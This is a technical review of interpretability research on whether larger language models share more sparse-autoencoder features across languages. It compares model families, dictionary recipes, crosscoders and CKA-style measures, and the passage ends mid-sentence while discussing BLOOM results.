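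Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on Arabic, Chinese or German, continued training its dictionary on the new activations, and checked which features had changed direction. The largest changes were in the last layers, where most features are specific to one language. If this holds for larger models, fine-tuning should affect overlap most near the output and less in the middle layers, where Anthropic found the most overlap. This is only a rough guide, because Haiku's fine-tuning was far more extensive than training on one language. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing base models, which have only been pretrained. Many developers of open models release them.

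### Layers and parameter counts

Larger models usually have more layers, which can distort the score. The extra layers are part of what makes these models larger, so they are not a confounder in the same sense as extra training text.

Suppose a model of any depth needs four layers to turn word pieces into concepts and four more to turn concepts back into words. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the overlap between languages is 0.1 in those eight layers and 0.3 in all the others. The average overlap would then be 0.17 in a 12-layer model and 0.28 in an 80-layer model, only because the deeper model has more middle layers. Its region of high overlap would also look much wider on a chart of relative depth.

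Very shallow models may not have room for a shared middle region. In Harrasse and colleagues' 4-layer models, multilingual scores were similar in every layer, without the rise and fall seen in the 12-layer models. They take this as a sign that the pattern appears only above a minimum model size. The difference could also come from the translated stories, since the two groups of models were trained on different text.

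Parameter counts can be misleading too, because they include the table that stores a vector for each token in the vocabulary. Multilingual models need large vocabularies, so the table makes up a large part of a small model. It accounts for 302 million of the 1 billion parameters in the smallest model in the Gemma 3 report, but only 1.4 billion of the 27 billion in the largest. Without the table and the image encoder, the largest model is about 37 times the size of the smallest, rather than 27 times. Leaving them out has little effect on the order of the models but would change the slope of any trend with size.

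### Which families come close to a clean comparison

Models in the same family can differ in training data as well as size, though researchers often treat size as the only difference. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, tested several families on mathematics problems in 15 languages. They found that size had the largest effect of any factor they studied and narrowed the gap between widely used and less widely used languages. A 32-billion-parameter model did about as well in Marathi as a 10-billion-parameter model did in English. They compared sizes within families on the assumption that this holds the architecture, tokenizer and pretraining mixture fixed. But their families include Gemma 3, whose larger models were trained on much more text, so their estimate of the effect of size probably includes some of the effect of extra data.

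The table compares the main candidates for a study of feature sharing.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Same data? | Same token count? | Same tokenizer? | Distilled? | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | Yes, in the same order | Yes, about 300 billion | Yes | No | Almost all English |
| BLOOM | 560M to 7.1B, and 176B | Yes | Yes up to 7.1B, about 350 billion | Yes | No | 46, about 70% non-English |
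| XGLM | 564M to 7.5B | Yes | Yes, about 500 billion | Yes | No | 30 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | No, the 1B model has no image encoder | No, 2 to 14 trillion | Yes | All sizes | Many, shares not published |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 235B | Largely | About 36 trillion for the series | Yes | Smaller models, after pretraining | 119 languages and dialects |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B, 405B | Largely | Roughly, about 15 trillion | Yes | No | Mostly English, 8 supported |
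| Llama 3.2 (text models) | 1B, 3B | Largely | Up to 9 trillion | Same as Llama 3.1 | Yes, from Llama 3.1 | Mostly English, 8 supported |
| Apertus | 8B, 70B | Mostly, one stage differs | Yes, 15 trillion | Yes | No | Over 1,800, about 40% non-English |

Gemma 3 is the most convenient family, because Gemma Scope 2 provides dictionaries for all its sizes. It is a poor choice for measuring a trend across the whole range, because the step from 1 to 4 billion parameters also doubles the training text and adds images. The 12 and 27 billion parameter models make a reasonably fair comparison, since both are distilled, both can process images, and the larger one trained on only 17% more tokens. In the next generation, the training data included audio for three of the smaller models but not for the largest, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

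Combining Llama generations to get a wider range of sizes causes a problem. Meta made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models by removing parts of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and then training what was left with help from larger models. Some of the small models' features may therefore be left over from the model they are being compared with. Qwen3 is a better option for comparing base models, because its small models were distilled from larger ones only after pretraining.

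EleutherAI's Pythia suite offers the cleanest comparison across sizes in the table because its models all trained on the same text in the same order. However, that text included so little in languages other than English that Zhou and colleagues used one of the models as a purely English model. The overlap between English and Chinese features in a Pythia model would mostly reflect how badly it handles Chinese.

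BLOOM is probably the closest to a clean multilingual suite. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) describes BLOOM's training text as about 70% non-English and notes that its developers released pretraining checkpoints. The languages include English, French and Chinese, the three that Anthropic used. BLOOM has five sizes up to 7.1 billion parameters, enough that a rise in feature sharing at every step would be unlikely by chance. XGLM has four sizes, all trained on the same 30 languages.

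The weakness of both families is their age. BLOOM was trained on 350 billion tokens, about a fortieth as many as Apertus. If sharing depends on a level of ability that only well-trained models reach, BLOOM might show no trend even though current models would. BLOOM's largest models also had the fewest training tokens for their size, with about 49 per parameter at 7.1 billion parameters compared with 625 at 560 million.

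Apertus, a Swiss project, is a much more modern alternative. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that both sizes trained on 15 trillion tokens with the same tokenizer, and they released the base models, intermediate checkpoints and the code to rebuild the training data. But two sizes can't establish a trend, and the two models followed slightly different schedules. The second of the five training stages introduced more carefully filtered English text, and only the 70-billion-parameter model went through it. The smaller model stayed on the first stage longer, then skipped to the third.

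The effect on the language mixture was probably tiny. If each stage drew on its sources in proportion to their listed sizes, and the later stages ended at the same point for both models, then non-English web text made up about 38.5% of the training tokens for both. The remaining difference is mainly in the quality of the English text.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, may be a bigger concern. The 70-billion-parameter model's peak rate was about a tenth of the smaller model's. Larger models often need a lower rate, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect they set this one too low, because the model didn't improve as expected when they reduced the rate at the end of training. The larger model may therefore have learned less from its 15 trillion tokens than it could have. If better training increases sharing, the comparison would understate the effect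 of size.

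## Comparisons across sizes with the same dictionary recipe

Using one dictionary recipe for every model avoids many of the differences between Anthropic's two dictionaries. Bogdanov and Huang did this, as did Karne, and their studies come closest to a fair comparison across sizes. Bogdanov and Huang mainly studied whether languages use shared features interchangeably, and Karne mainly studied whether automatically written descriptions of features remain accurate in other languages, but both studies included models of several sizes. *Qwen-Scope* contains a smaller comparison of the same kind.

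### Mathematics problems in six languages

Bogdanov and Huang gave five models the same 250 grade-school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The models wrote out their reasoning in the language of each problem. For each model, Bogdanov and Huang kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six languages, so each model has its own set of problems.

They then trained a separate SAE on each layer's activations from these solutions, with 128 active features per token and an expansion factor of 4. They tested only the layers where activations were arranged most similarly across languages, as measured by CKA. For the two Qwen models, this excluded nearly the first 60% of layers, including the middle ones, where Anthropic found the most overlap.

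The comparison pairs tokens from two languages by their distance from the end of the reasoning. The last token of the English solution goes with the last token of the Chinese one, and so on for up to 500 tokens. Further back, the paired tokens are less likely to belong to the same step of the solution. The solutions also aren't translations of each other, because the model wrote each one independently. Both factors would tend to lower the score compared with a test on translated sentences.

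The table gives the results for the plain SAEs, which Bogdanov and Huang trained only to reconstruct activations. Each range of shared fractions covers all the layers they tested.

| Model | Problems solved in all six languages | Dictionary width | Average training vectors per dictionary | Shared fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 151 | 8,192 | 252,000 | 11–62% |
| Qwen3-4B | 202 | 10,240 | 387,000 | 13–51% |
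| Gemma-3-4B | 137 | 10,240 | 122,000 | 87–96% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 63 | 12,288 | 59,000 | 1–17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 | 12,288 | 46,000 | 4–6% |

The two Qwen models have similar score ranges, while models of similar size from different families score far apart. Bogdanov and Huang suggest that architecture matters more than scale. The scores fit this, but the families also differ in training data and tokenizer, and the dictionaries are less well matched than one would expect from a shared recipe.

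The main problem is the small amount of training data. Bogdanov and Huang's published totals, such as 0.79 million vectors for Llama, cover all of a model's tested layers, so each dictionary had only a fraction of that. Llama's dictionaries were trained on solutions to 42 problems, and its scores come from nine others. Features learned from so few problems may be tied to particular wordings and fire unpredictably on new ones, which would lower the overlap.

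Even the Qwen dictionaries were trained on little data by the usual standards. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, most features in dictionaries trained on several hundred times as many activations still did not reappear when the seed changed. Bogdanov and Huang trained only one plain SAE per layer, so we don't know how much their scores would vary between seeds.

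### The two Qwen models

The comparison between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B is the best matched in the study. The models belong to the same generation and share a tokenizer, and their dictionaries have the same expansion factor and number of active features. Only the width differs, by a quarter, and the reconstruction errors are close. In the layers for which Bogdanov and Huang report them, they are 0.15–0.21 for the smaller model and 0.17–0.23 for the larger.

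Whether the larger model shares more features across languages depends on the layer. The next table pairs layers at the same or nearly the same relative depth. The last two columns are for the second kind of SAE, which Bogdanov and Huang also trained to give similar features to the same problem in different languages.

| Relative depth | 1.7B, plain SAE | 4B, plain SAE | 1.7B, second SAE | 4B, second SAE |
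|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 11.5% | 15.5% | 17.4% | 26.6% |
| 75% | 17.8% | 24.2% | 45.3% | 44.7% |
| 86% | 30.3% | 37.0% | 51.3% | 55.5% |
| 89% | 40.2% | 40.0% | 59.4% | 61.8% |
| 92–93% | 49.3% | 42.6% | 64.3% | 62.0% |
| 96–97% | 62.4% | 51.4% | 66.7% | 68.7% |

With the plain SAEs, the larger model shares more up to a depth of 86%, the two are level at 89%, and the smaller model shares more after that. Peak sharing is higher in the smaller model, 62.4% to 51.4%, but the averages over all tested layers are close, at 27% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger one. With the second SAE, the larger model is slightly ahead even at the deepest layer. None of these differences is close to a doubling, but the larger model has only 2.4 times as many parameters (4 billion to 1.7 billion), and a trend could easily be too small to see over such a short range.

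The high scores in the last layers may also have little to do with mathematics. Bogdanov and Huang looked at some of the features most consistently active across languages just before the answer. Most of them responded to punctuation and set phrases, such as the full stop after a final number or the verb in "the answer is". Solutions in all six languages end similarly, so these features would raise the shared fraction even if the models reasoned about the problems differently in each language.

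The choice of problems could hide an effect of model size. If a model fails a problem in Russian because its Russian features are poorly connected to its English ones, that problem is excluded from the data. The smaller model failed more often, so more of its weakest cases are missing. The larger model's set probably contains harder problems, which could move its score in either direction. Scoring both models only on problems that both solved would remove the difference in difficulty, but it would not restore the missing cases.

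### Swapping feature values between languages

Two languages can activate the same feature and still use it differently. Bogdanov and Huang tested for this by moving feature values from one language's solution into another's. The steps, with Chinese as the source and English as the target, are as follows:

1. Encode the activation vectors at matching positions in the English and Chinese solutions to the same problem.
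2. Find the features that are active in both, and replace their English values with the Chinese ones.
3. Decode the result and add back the part of the English activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct.
4. Put this vector into the English run, let the later layers finish, and measure how much the model's prediction after the last reasoning token changes.

They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. They divided it by the number of shared features, because swapping more features usually disturbs the model more. If the languages use a shared feature in the same way, replacing its value in one language with its value in the other should disturb the model only slightly.

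The controls used values from a different problem or shuffled the correct values among the shared features. The table gives the disturbance per shared feature, multiplied by 1,000, for one layer of each of three models with plain SAEs.

| Source of the new values | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem, other language | 8.1 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Different problem | 9.2 | 11.4 | 8.1 |
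| Same problem, values shuffled | 19.4 | 12.7 | 64.5 |

In both Qwen models, values from the same problem were the best substitute, so the shared features carry some information about the problem. They don't seem to carry much, because values from a different problem caused only 14% more disturbance in the smaller model and 30% more in the larger one.

This test doesn't give a clear answer on size either. At every depth in the earlier table, swapping caused less disturbance per shared feature in the larger Qwen model. That could mean its languages use shared features more interchangeably, or that larger models are harder to disturb. Shuffled values also disturbed the larger model less. Swapping caused 42% as much disturbance as shuffling in the smaller model and 69% as much in the larger one, which favours the smaller model. Using a different problem as the control favours the larger one.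 Both results are weak evidence because the controls come from a single layer per model, at slightly different depths.

Across model families, feature overlap between languages was a poor guide to whether their feature values could be interchanged. At one layer of Gemma, the languages shared 96.5% of their active features, but swapping the shared features' values between languages changed the model's most likely next token 63% of the time. In Llama, where the languages shared about 6%, swapping changed it at most 18% of the time. This is partly because a swap in Gemma replaces around 16 times as many values, but the average disturbance per shared feature was also no lower in Gemma than in Llama.

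### Near-total overlap in Gemma

Gemma's score is probably not evidence of shared content. Values from a different problem worked slightly better than values from the same problem, which Bogdanov and Huang explain by noting that Gemma shares about 90% of its active features whatever the problem. The baseline for unrelated text is then about 0.9, as high as the score, so correcting for it leaves a score of about zero.

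This result may come from how Bogdanov and Huang encoded the activations. They trained the SAEs on normalized activations, in which each coordinate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. But for the swapping test, which appears to be the source of the shared fractions, they encoded unnormalized activations.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one coordinate is close to 1,000 on every token while the others are near 1. After normalization, all the coordinates have a similar influence on which features are active. Without normalization, a feature that gives the large coordinate a weight of 0.1 gets 100 from that coordinate alone, more than the others could normally contribute. The same features will then be among the top 128 on nearly every token, whatever the language or problem.

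Gemma's activations contain some coordinates that are much larger than the rest. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) found that these coordinates distort measures of similarity between languages, so they set them to zero before comparing directions in Gemma models. Bogdanov and Huang repeated the swapping test with normalized activations on a few layers and found that the number of shared features changed. For the Gemma layer, the repeat produced no valid swaps. Their procedure skips a swap when the two vectors share no features, so the overlap may have disappeared, but an error in the script could produce the same result. Bogdanov and Huang draw no conclusion from it.

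Karne's results for the same family also suggest that the score is too high. The baseline shared fraction for English and Russian is only 0.23 in Gemma-3-27B and almost the same in the 1B and 12B models. The 4B model is between those two in size, so a true baseline near 0.9 would be strange. Solutions to school mathematics problems are more alike than random sentences, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

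Gemma-3-4B has some features that work across languages. Nguyen and colleagues used English sentences alone to choose a feature that fires on words for "not" in English, Vietnamese, French and Chinese. Adding its direction while the model translated a sentence inserted a negation, and subtracting it removed one, at least 91% of the time in all four languages. A single feature can't show how common such features are. An earlier study they cite, *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, found that most features recurring across languages did not have the same effect in each. Nguyen and colleagues tested individual features in only one model per family, so their results on features can't show a trend with size.

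The gap between Gemma and Llama is therefore weak evidence about how much model families differ. Without Gemma, the differences between families are smaller but still larger than the difference between the two Qwen models. The same encoding problem may have affected the Qwen scores, but Bogdanov and Huang don't report those scores with normalized activations.

### Gemma 3 from 1 to 27 billion parameters

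Karne's comparison covers a much wider range of sizes and uses the same texts for every model. It starts from 300 sentences, each in English, Russian, Serbian in Latin script and Serbian in Cyrillic script. Each version is paired with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, which makes 3,600 texts. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked them and corrected 4% of the English ones, 9% of the Russian and 29% of the Serbian.

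This design shows how much of the active set changes when only one aspect of the text changes. The figures below are averages over all layers of Gemma-3-27B.

| What differs between the two texts | Mean overlap ($J$) |
|---|---|
| Script only (Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English and English paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language, with the same script (Serbian and Russian) | 0.50 |
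| Script, language and wording (English and Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| All of these and the content (English and unrelated Russian) | 0.13 |

Karne repeated the analysis on Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-12B with dictionaries of the same width, 16,384 features, and a similarly low L0. At all three sizes, changing the script changed the set of active features less than changing the language did, and translated paraphrases overlapped far more than unrelated sentences. The curves for the 1B model were noisier. Karne concludes that the pattern is robust to model size, but does not claim that overlap grows with size.

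The results by size are shown as curves on a chart, with no averages for the two smaller models, so we can't calculate how much the overlap changed. Karne would probably have mentioned a doubling between 1 and 27 billion parameters, since the comparison was meant to check whether the results depend on size, but this is a guess. A smaller increase could easily have gone unmentioned.

Because the baselines are nearly identical, correcting for them shouldn't change which model scores higher, so the raw curves are enough to rank the three models. The similar baselines also suggest that larger Gemma models don't simply have more features that fire on any text, at least in these dictionaries.

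Karne kept the width equal, which makes the larger models' dictionaries coarser. Gemma 3's activation vectors have 1,152 entries at 1B and 5,376 at 27B, so the expansion factor falls from about 14 to 3. The coarser dictionary probably raises the 27B model's score, although the low L0 could have the opposite effect. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* gives an L0 of 10–20 for the sparsest dictionaries, so two with the same label could differ in L0 by up to a factor of two.

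The larger Gemma models also trained on more text, so a rise in overlap from 1B to 27B would be hard to attribute to size. A flat result would be more informative. It would mean that size and extra training text together made little difference, unless something in the dictionaries obscured an effect. Karne released the texts and code, and the dictionaries are public, so another researcher could calculate the missing averages without training anything.

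When Karne switched the 27B model to a dictionary of 262,000 features, overlap fell by a similar amount throughout the model. Karne attributes the fall to sparser activation in the wider dictionary. Feature splitting could also explain it, and the two explanations are hard to separate because a wider dictionary with the same L0 has a smaller share of its features active. Either way, comparing a small model's score from a narrow dictionary with a large model's score from a wide one would be a mistake, because the wider dictionary could hide a real increase in overlap.

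A last check used Llama-3.1-8B, with a different set of SAEs twice as wide as Karne's main ones. The overlap between the two Serbian scripts averaged 0.48, compared with 0.73 for Gemma-3-27B. Because the two models also differ in family, tokenizer and dictionary, this gap can't be attributed to size alone. The three Gemma models are a much better test, and the chart shows a stable pattern across them, with no increase reported.

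### Toxicity features in two Qwen models

*Qwen-Scope* reports a small advantage for the larger model, although it measured how languages share features for one concept rather than for whole sentences. The researchers took toxic and harmless texts in 13 languages and ran them through Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. For each feature $f$ and each language, they calculated

$$\Delta_f = P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{harmless})$$

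where a feature fires if it is active on any token of the text. They ranked the features by $\Delta_f$ separately for each language and computed the Jaccard index between the top ten in one language and the top ten in another.

Overlap was highest in the middle layers and between European languages. The larger model had "somewhat stronger and more stable overlap overall". Its dictionaries had the same expansion factor and L0 as the smaller model's but were twice as wide. Since Karne found less overlap in a wider dictionary, the extra width probably doesn't explain the larger model's greater overlap.

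With only ten features per language, the score moves in large steps. Two lists with four features in common have a Jaccard index of 4/16, or 0.25, and one more shared feature raises it to 5/15, or 0.33. The order of the features is also uncertain, because each probability is estimated from 2,000 texts. If many features detect toxic text about equally well, which of them reach the top ten will depend on chance. The larger model could have a higher score only because a few of its features stand out more clearly.

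A second test partly avoids this problem. The researchers took the features that best identified toxic text in English and used them, without further training, to classify texts in the other languages. This worked well in many languages, especially with the larger model. This suggests that the larger model's English toxicity features respond to the same kind of content in other languages, though the larger model may also just be better at recognizing toxic text. In English, the best layer of each model had an F1 score above 0.90.

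*Qwen-Scope* also gives these results as charts without stating the average overlap for each model. The results cover only one concept and one pair of models, so they count as modest evidence that larger models share more features across languages.

### Public dictionaries for further comparisons

Google and Alibaba have released enough dictionaries for other researchers to make much better comparisons. Google DeepMind (2025) published Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, and *Qwen-Scope* followed in May 2026. The table lists the residual-stream SAEs in both releases.

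| | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 3 at 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Qwen3 at 1.7B, 8B and 30B; Qwen3.5 at 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B |
| Base or fine-tuned | Both, at every size | Base, except Qwen3.5-27B |
| Equal across sizes | Width and target L0 | Expansion factor and L0 (except some wider dictionaries) |
| Widths at every layer | 16,000 and 262,000 | 32,000 to 128,000, depending on the model |
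| Largest sweep | Four widths up to 1 million and three L0 targets, at four layers | Two values of L0 |
| Extra seeds | At one setting | None listed |

Gemma Scope 2 comes close to the full sweep over widths and sparsities that a fair comparison needs. At about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of each model's depth, it has residual-stream dictionaries for all 12 combinations of width and L0. A researcher could compare models at equal width, then check whether the result holds at different widths. For instance, a 16,000-feature dictionary for the 1B model and a 65,000-feature dictionary for the 27B model have similar expansion factors, about 14 and 12. With the extra seeds, the researcher could also estimate how much the overlap varies by chance, at least at one setting.

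McDougall and colleagues also changed the training method in a way that makes L0 easier to match. Instead of charging a fixed price for each active feature, they penalized the distance from a target number, $L_0^*$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^*}\left(\lVert a\rVert_0 - L_0^*\right)^2$$

The last term grows when a token has too many or too few active features, which pushes every dictionary towards the same L0 regardless of model size. The target is an average, so the number of active features still varies from token to token.

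A further penalty discouraged features that fire very often, and McDougall and colleagues report that it can eliminate features active on more than 10% of tokens. The penalty should lower the overlap between unrelated texts and may help explain why Karne's baselines hardly changed with model size. The signals behind the eliminated features remain in the model, so they must end up in other features or in the reconstruction error.

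Qwen-Scope has fewer settings, but it includes a pair of models that can be compared without choosing between equal width and equal expansion factor. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLP layers into many parts and uses only a few of them on each token. Its activation vectors have 2,048 entries, as do those of Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen-Scope provides dictionaries for both base models with about 32,000 features and an L0 of 50, so the width, expansion factor and L0 are all equal. Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B form a second such pair.

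Researchers using these dictionaries should leave out the first token of each text. The Qwen team excluded activations with extreme values when training the dictionaries, and in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B most such activations came from the first token, so the features active on that token may be meaningless.

Mixture-of-experts models also have no single clear measure of size for this comparison. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 18 times as many parameters as Qwen3-1.7B but uses only about 3 billion of them on any one token. If it shared more features across languages, the cause could be the larger total number of parameters, the modest increase in computation per token, or the division into experts. Different languages might use different experts, which could reduce sharing in a way that wouldn't happen in an ordinary model of the same size.

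## Measuring sharing without a separate dictionary for each model

Even with well-matched pairs of dictionaries, a researcher must choose what to keep equal. Training one dictionary for several models avoids most of that choice. A researcher can also compare the models' activations directly, without a dictionary, or change a feature and check whether the output changes in the same way in every language. These three approaches have different weaknesses, so a trend that appeared in all of them would be hard to attribute to the method.

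### One dictionary for several models

*SharedSAE* describes a single set of features for four base models of about 1 billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. Training works as follows:

1. Every model reads the same text with its own tokenizer. A program cuts the token sequences into stretches that spell out the same words, and takes each model's activation vector at the end of each stretch.
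2. Each model has its own encoder, which converts its vector into activations for the common features. Feature 500 therefore has an activation in all four models.
3. The program rescales each model's list of activations to the same length, adds the lists together and selects the 128 features with the highest totals. All the models must use these features for that stretch of text, but each keeps its own activation values.
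4. Each model's decoder rebuilds its activation vector from the selected features. It also has to rebuild the vector from each of the other models' activations, which pushes feature 500 to have the same meaning everywhere.

Half the time, a single randomly chosen model selects the features for all of them. If $a_m$ is model $m$'s list of activations and $u$ is the randomly chosen model, the selected set is

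$$I = \begin{cases}\text{TopK}\left(\sum_m \dfrac{a_m}{\lVert a_m\rVert}\right) & \text{with probability } 0.5\\[2ex] \text{TopK}(a_u) & \text{with probability } 0.5\end{cases}$$

This model dropout teaches every encoder to select features without help, so a researcher can later run one model on its own.

Sharing the features cost little accuracy. The table gives the percentage of the variance in each model's activations that the dictionaries explained.

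| | Qwen3 | Llama-3.2 | OLMo-2 | Gemma-3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dictionary | 83.8 | 80.7 | 81.2 | 86.8 | 83.1 |
| Shared dictionary, model running alone | 80.4 | 79.4 | 79.5 | 82.1 | 80.3 |

When each model selected features alone, all four agreed on an average of 59 of the 128 features per token. A typical feature's activations had a correlation of 0.79 between models, 1.8 times as high as for the best-matching features of separate dictionaries. Training directly rewards both kinds of agreement, which makes them weaker evidence that the models share features. Correlations between models were lower for two scores that training did not reward: how a feature relates to the model's input (0.52) and how it affects the output (0.48). The models may therefore use the same feature somewhat differently.

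A researcher can also add a new model after freezing the dictionary. This involves training only the new model's encoder, decoder and offsets, using the original models to determine which features it should select. When the developers left out each of the four models in turn and added it back this way, the dictionary explained about 98% as much of that model's variance as a separate dictionary did. Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different architecture, reached 97% with model dropout and 43% without it.

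None of this shows whether larger models share more features across languages. The main tests used four models of about 1 billion parameters, and the largest model added later has about 2 billion. The training text was English, and the activations came from about 85% of the way through each model, past the middle layers where overlap between languages tends to peak. A search for particular concepts found a feature for positive or negative evaluation that activated in two languages, but a single feature is weak evidence of how much the models share overall.

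### Scoring a small and a large model in the same features

To compare model sizes, a researcher could train a common dictionary on two models, such as Gemma 3 at 1 and 12 billion parameters, using text in several languages. The researcher would then run each model separately on an English sentence and its Chinese translation. This would give four sets of active features, all drawn from the same list. Each model's score would be the overlap between its English and Chinese sets, measured at the same dictionary width and the same number of active features. If the dictionary has split the feature for "large" by language, it has done so for both models.

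A common dictionary, unlike separate ones, also lets the researcher compare the models feature by feature. For example, a feature for floods might be active in the large model on both sentences, but in the small model only on the English one. Counting such cases for each feature shows which concepts account for a difference in the overall scores.

The main weakness is that training pushes the models towards selecting the same features. If they always selected identical features for the same text, their active sets would match in both English and Chinese, so their overlap scores would be equal however different the models were. The models agree on 59 features out of 128, so their scores can still differ, but they would probably understate the difference between the models. A gap in the scores would therefore be good evidence of a difference, while finding no gap would be much harder to interpret.

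The encoders can also make a model seem to share a feature when it doesn't. Suppose the small model represents "large" along one direction in English and along a perpendicular one in Chinese. Its encoder can activate the same common feature for both directions. But its decoder has only one direction for that feature, and a direction halfway between the two captures only half the variance of each. The small model would get a high overlap score despite poor reconstruction, so researchers should report the reconstruction error for each model in each language.

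The dictionary may also fit one model better than another. In the four-model test, Gemma-3 lost about 5% of its explained variance by sharing a dictionary, and Llama-3.2 lost less than 2%. The imbalance could be worse between models of different sizes, because a large model probably has features that a small one lacks. Adding the large model to a dictionary built from small ones would leave those features in the reconstruction error. Starting with the large model and adding the small one would reverse the bias, so the comparison should be run in both orders and give the same result.

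### Crosscoders and the null test

A crosscoder is an earlier kind of common dictionary. It combines several sets of activations into one list of feature activations, then uses separate decoders to rebuild each set. The sets can come from different models, or from different languages in one model. In the notation of Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026), in *CHRONOLENS*,

$$f = \text{TopK}\left(\text{ReLU}\left(\sum_c x_c W_{\text{enc}}^c + b\right)\right), \qquad \hat x_c = f\,W_{\text{dec}}^c + b^c$$

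where $x_c$ is the activation vector from language $c$. A feature has only one activation value for all the languages, so what distinguishes them is the length of its decoder vector in each. When the sets come from different models, this design needs all of them to select the features, and reconstruction gets worse if only one does. In the *SharedSAE* tests, a crosscoder explained 57% of the variance on average, compared with 80% for the shared dictionary.

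Bhatia and colleagues used crosscoders to study how parliamentary language has changed since 1803 in English, German, Italian, Polish and Turkish. They count a feature as shared if its longest decoder vector is at most four times as long as its shortest. They count it as specific to one language if its longest decoder vector is at least four times as long as the second longest.

A sparsity penalty can distort this classification. Many crosscoders use an L1 penalty, which grows with the strength of active features and not just their number. Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking features, and it may shrink them more in some languages than in others. Suppose a feature's decoder vectors have lengths of 1.0 in English and 0.3 in Polish, a ratio of 3.3. If the penalty shortens them by 0.1 each, to 0.9 and 0.2, the ratio rises to 4.5. In a crosscoder for these two languages, the feature would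 change from shared to English-specific even though the model has not changed. Bhatia and colleagues avoid the penalty by keeping only the strongest activations in each batch. They also check whether the direction of each apparently language-specific feature helps to explain activations in the other languages, and relabel the feature as shared if it does.

As another safeguard, Bhatia and colleagues train a null crosscoder. They use the same data, dictionary size and procedure, but fill every language's position with sentences from a mix of all the languages. The positions then differ only by chance, so any features that look specific come from the method. They trust the division into shared and specific features only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many specific features as the null one.

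The null test rules out random variation and an arbitrary cutoff as the source of most of the specific features, but it doesn't show what the remaining ones represent. The sentences in *CHRONOLENS* are matched by length and topic but are not translations of each other, so a feature could look specific to Polish because of what Polish politicians tend to discuss.

Researchers can't apply the same shuffle to models of different sizes, because the models' activation vectors have different lengths and an encoder accepts only one length. They could reasonably substitute a crosscoder trained on two models of the same size that differ only in their random starting points. If that crosscoder had nearly as many model-specific features as one trained on a small and a large model, the difference in size would not be needed to explain those features.

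### Comparing activations directly

Measures that use the activations themselves avoid the choice of width, L0 and dictionary seed. One of the most common is linear CKA. The researcher runs $n$ sentences and their translations through a model and puts the activation vectors from one layer into two matrices, $X$ for English and $Y$ for Chinese, with one row per sentence. After subtracting each language's average vector from its rows, the score is

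$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if the two languages arrange the sentences in the same pattern, and lower if sentences that are close together in English are far apart in Chinese.

CKA ignores rotation, so it can equal 1 even if English and Chinese content lie along separate directions and share no features. For this reason, *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) reports a Jaccard index of the 64 most active neurons alongside its CKA scores.

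CKA can also be too high to show a trend. In *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026), Mistral-7B had an average CKA of 0.9997 for English with French and with German, so a larger model could hardly score higher. The comparison paired tokens by position, and the fifth token of an English sentence often doesn't correspond to the fifth token of the French one, so shared meaning probably doesn't explain the whole score. Zhou and colleagues warn that a few directions with very high variance can dominate CKA, which may have happened here.

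Larger models also tend to score higher by chance. Gröger and colleagues show that for unrelated data the expected score grows roughly in proportion to $d/n$, the number of dimensions in the activation vector divided by the number of sentences. If the activations vary equally in every direction, the expected score is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,000 sentences, that is 0.51 for vectors with 1,024 dimensions and 0.67 for vectors with 2,048. Real activations vary mostly in fewer directions, so their chance scores are lower, but a comparison across model sizes still needs a shuffled baseline for each model.

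Translation retrieval is closer to the question of shared features. The procedure is simple:

1. Compute one activation vector for each English sentence and each Chinese translation, and subtract each language's average.
2. For each English vector, find the Chinese vector that points in the most similar direction.
3. Report how often that vector belongs to the correct translation.

Retrieval fails if the languages use separate directions, as Zhou and colleagues found for separately trained models before they rotated the activations. With $n$ sentences to choose from, chance accuracy is $1/n$ for a model of any size. Accuracy also depends on $n$ and on how similar the sentences are, so every model needs to be tested on the same set. If the set is too easy, all the models will score near 100%.

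### Results across sizes in BLOOM

Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, tested the five BLOOM models of up to 7.1 billion parameters with a measure similar to retrieval. They ran 100 Bible verses in nine languages through each model, averaged the activation of every MLP neuron over each verse's tokens, and joined the averages from all layers into one vector. They then calculated

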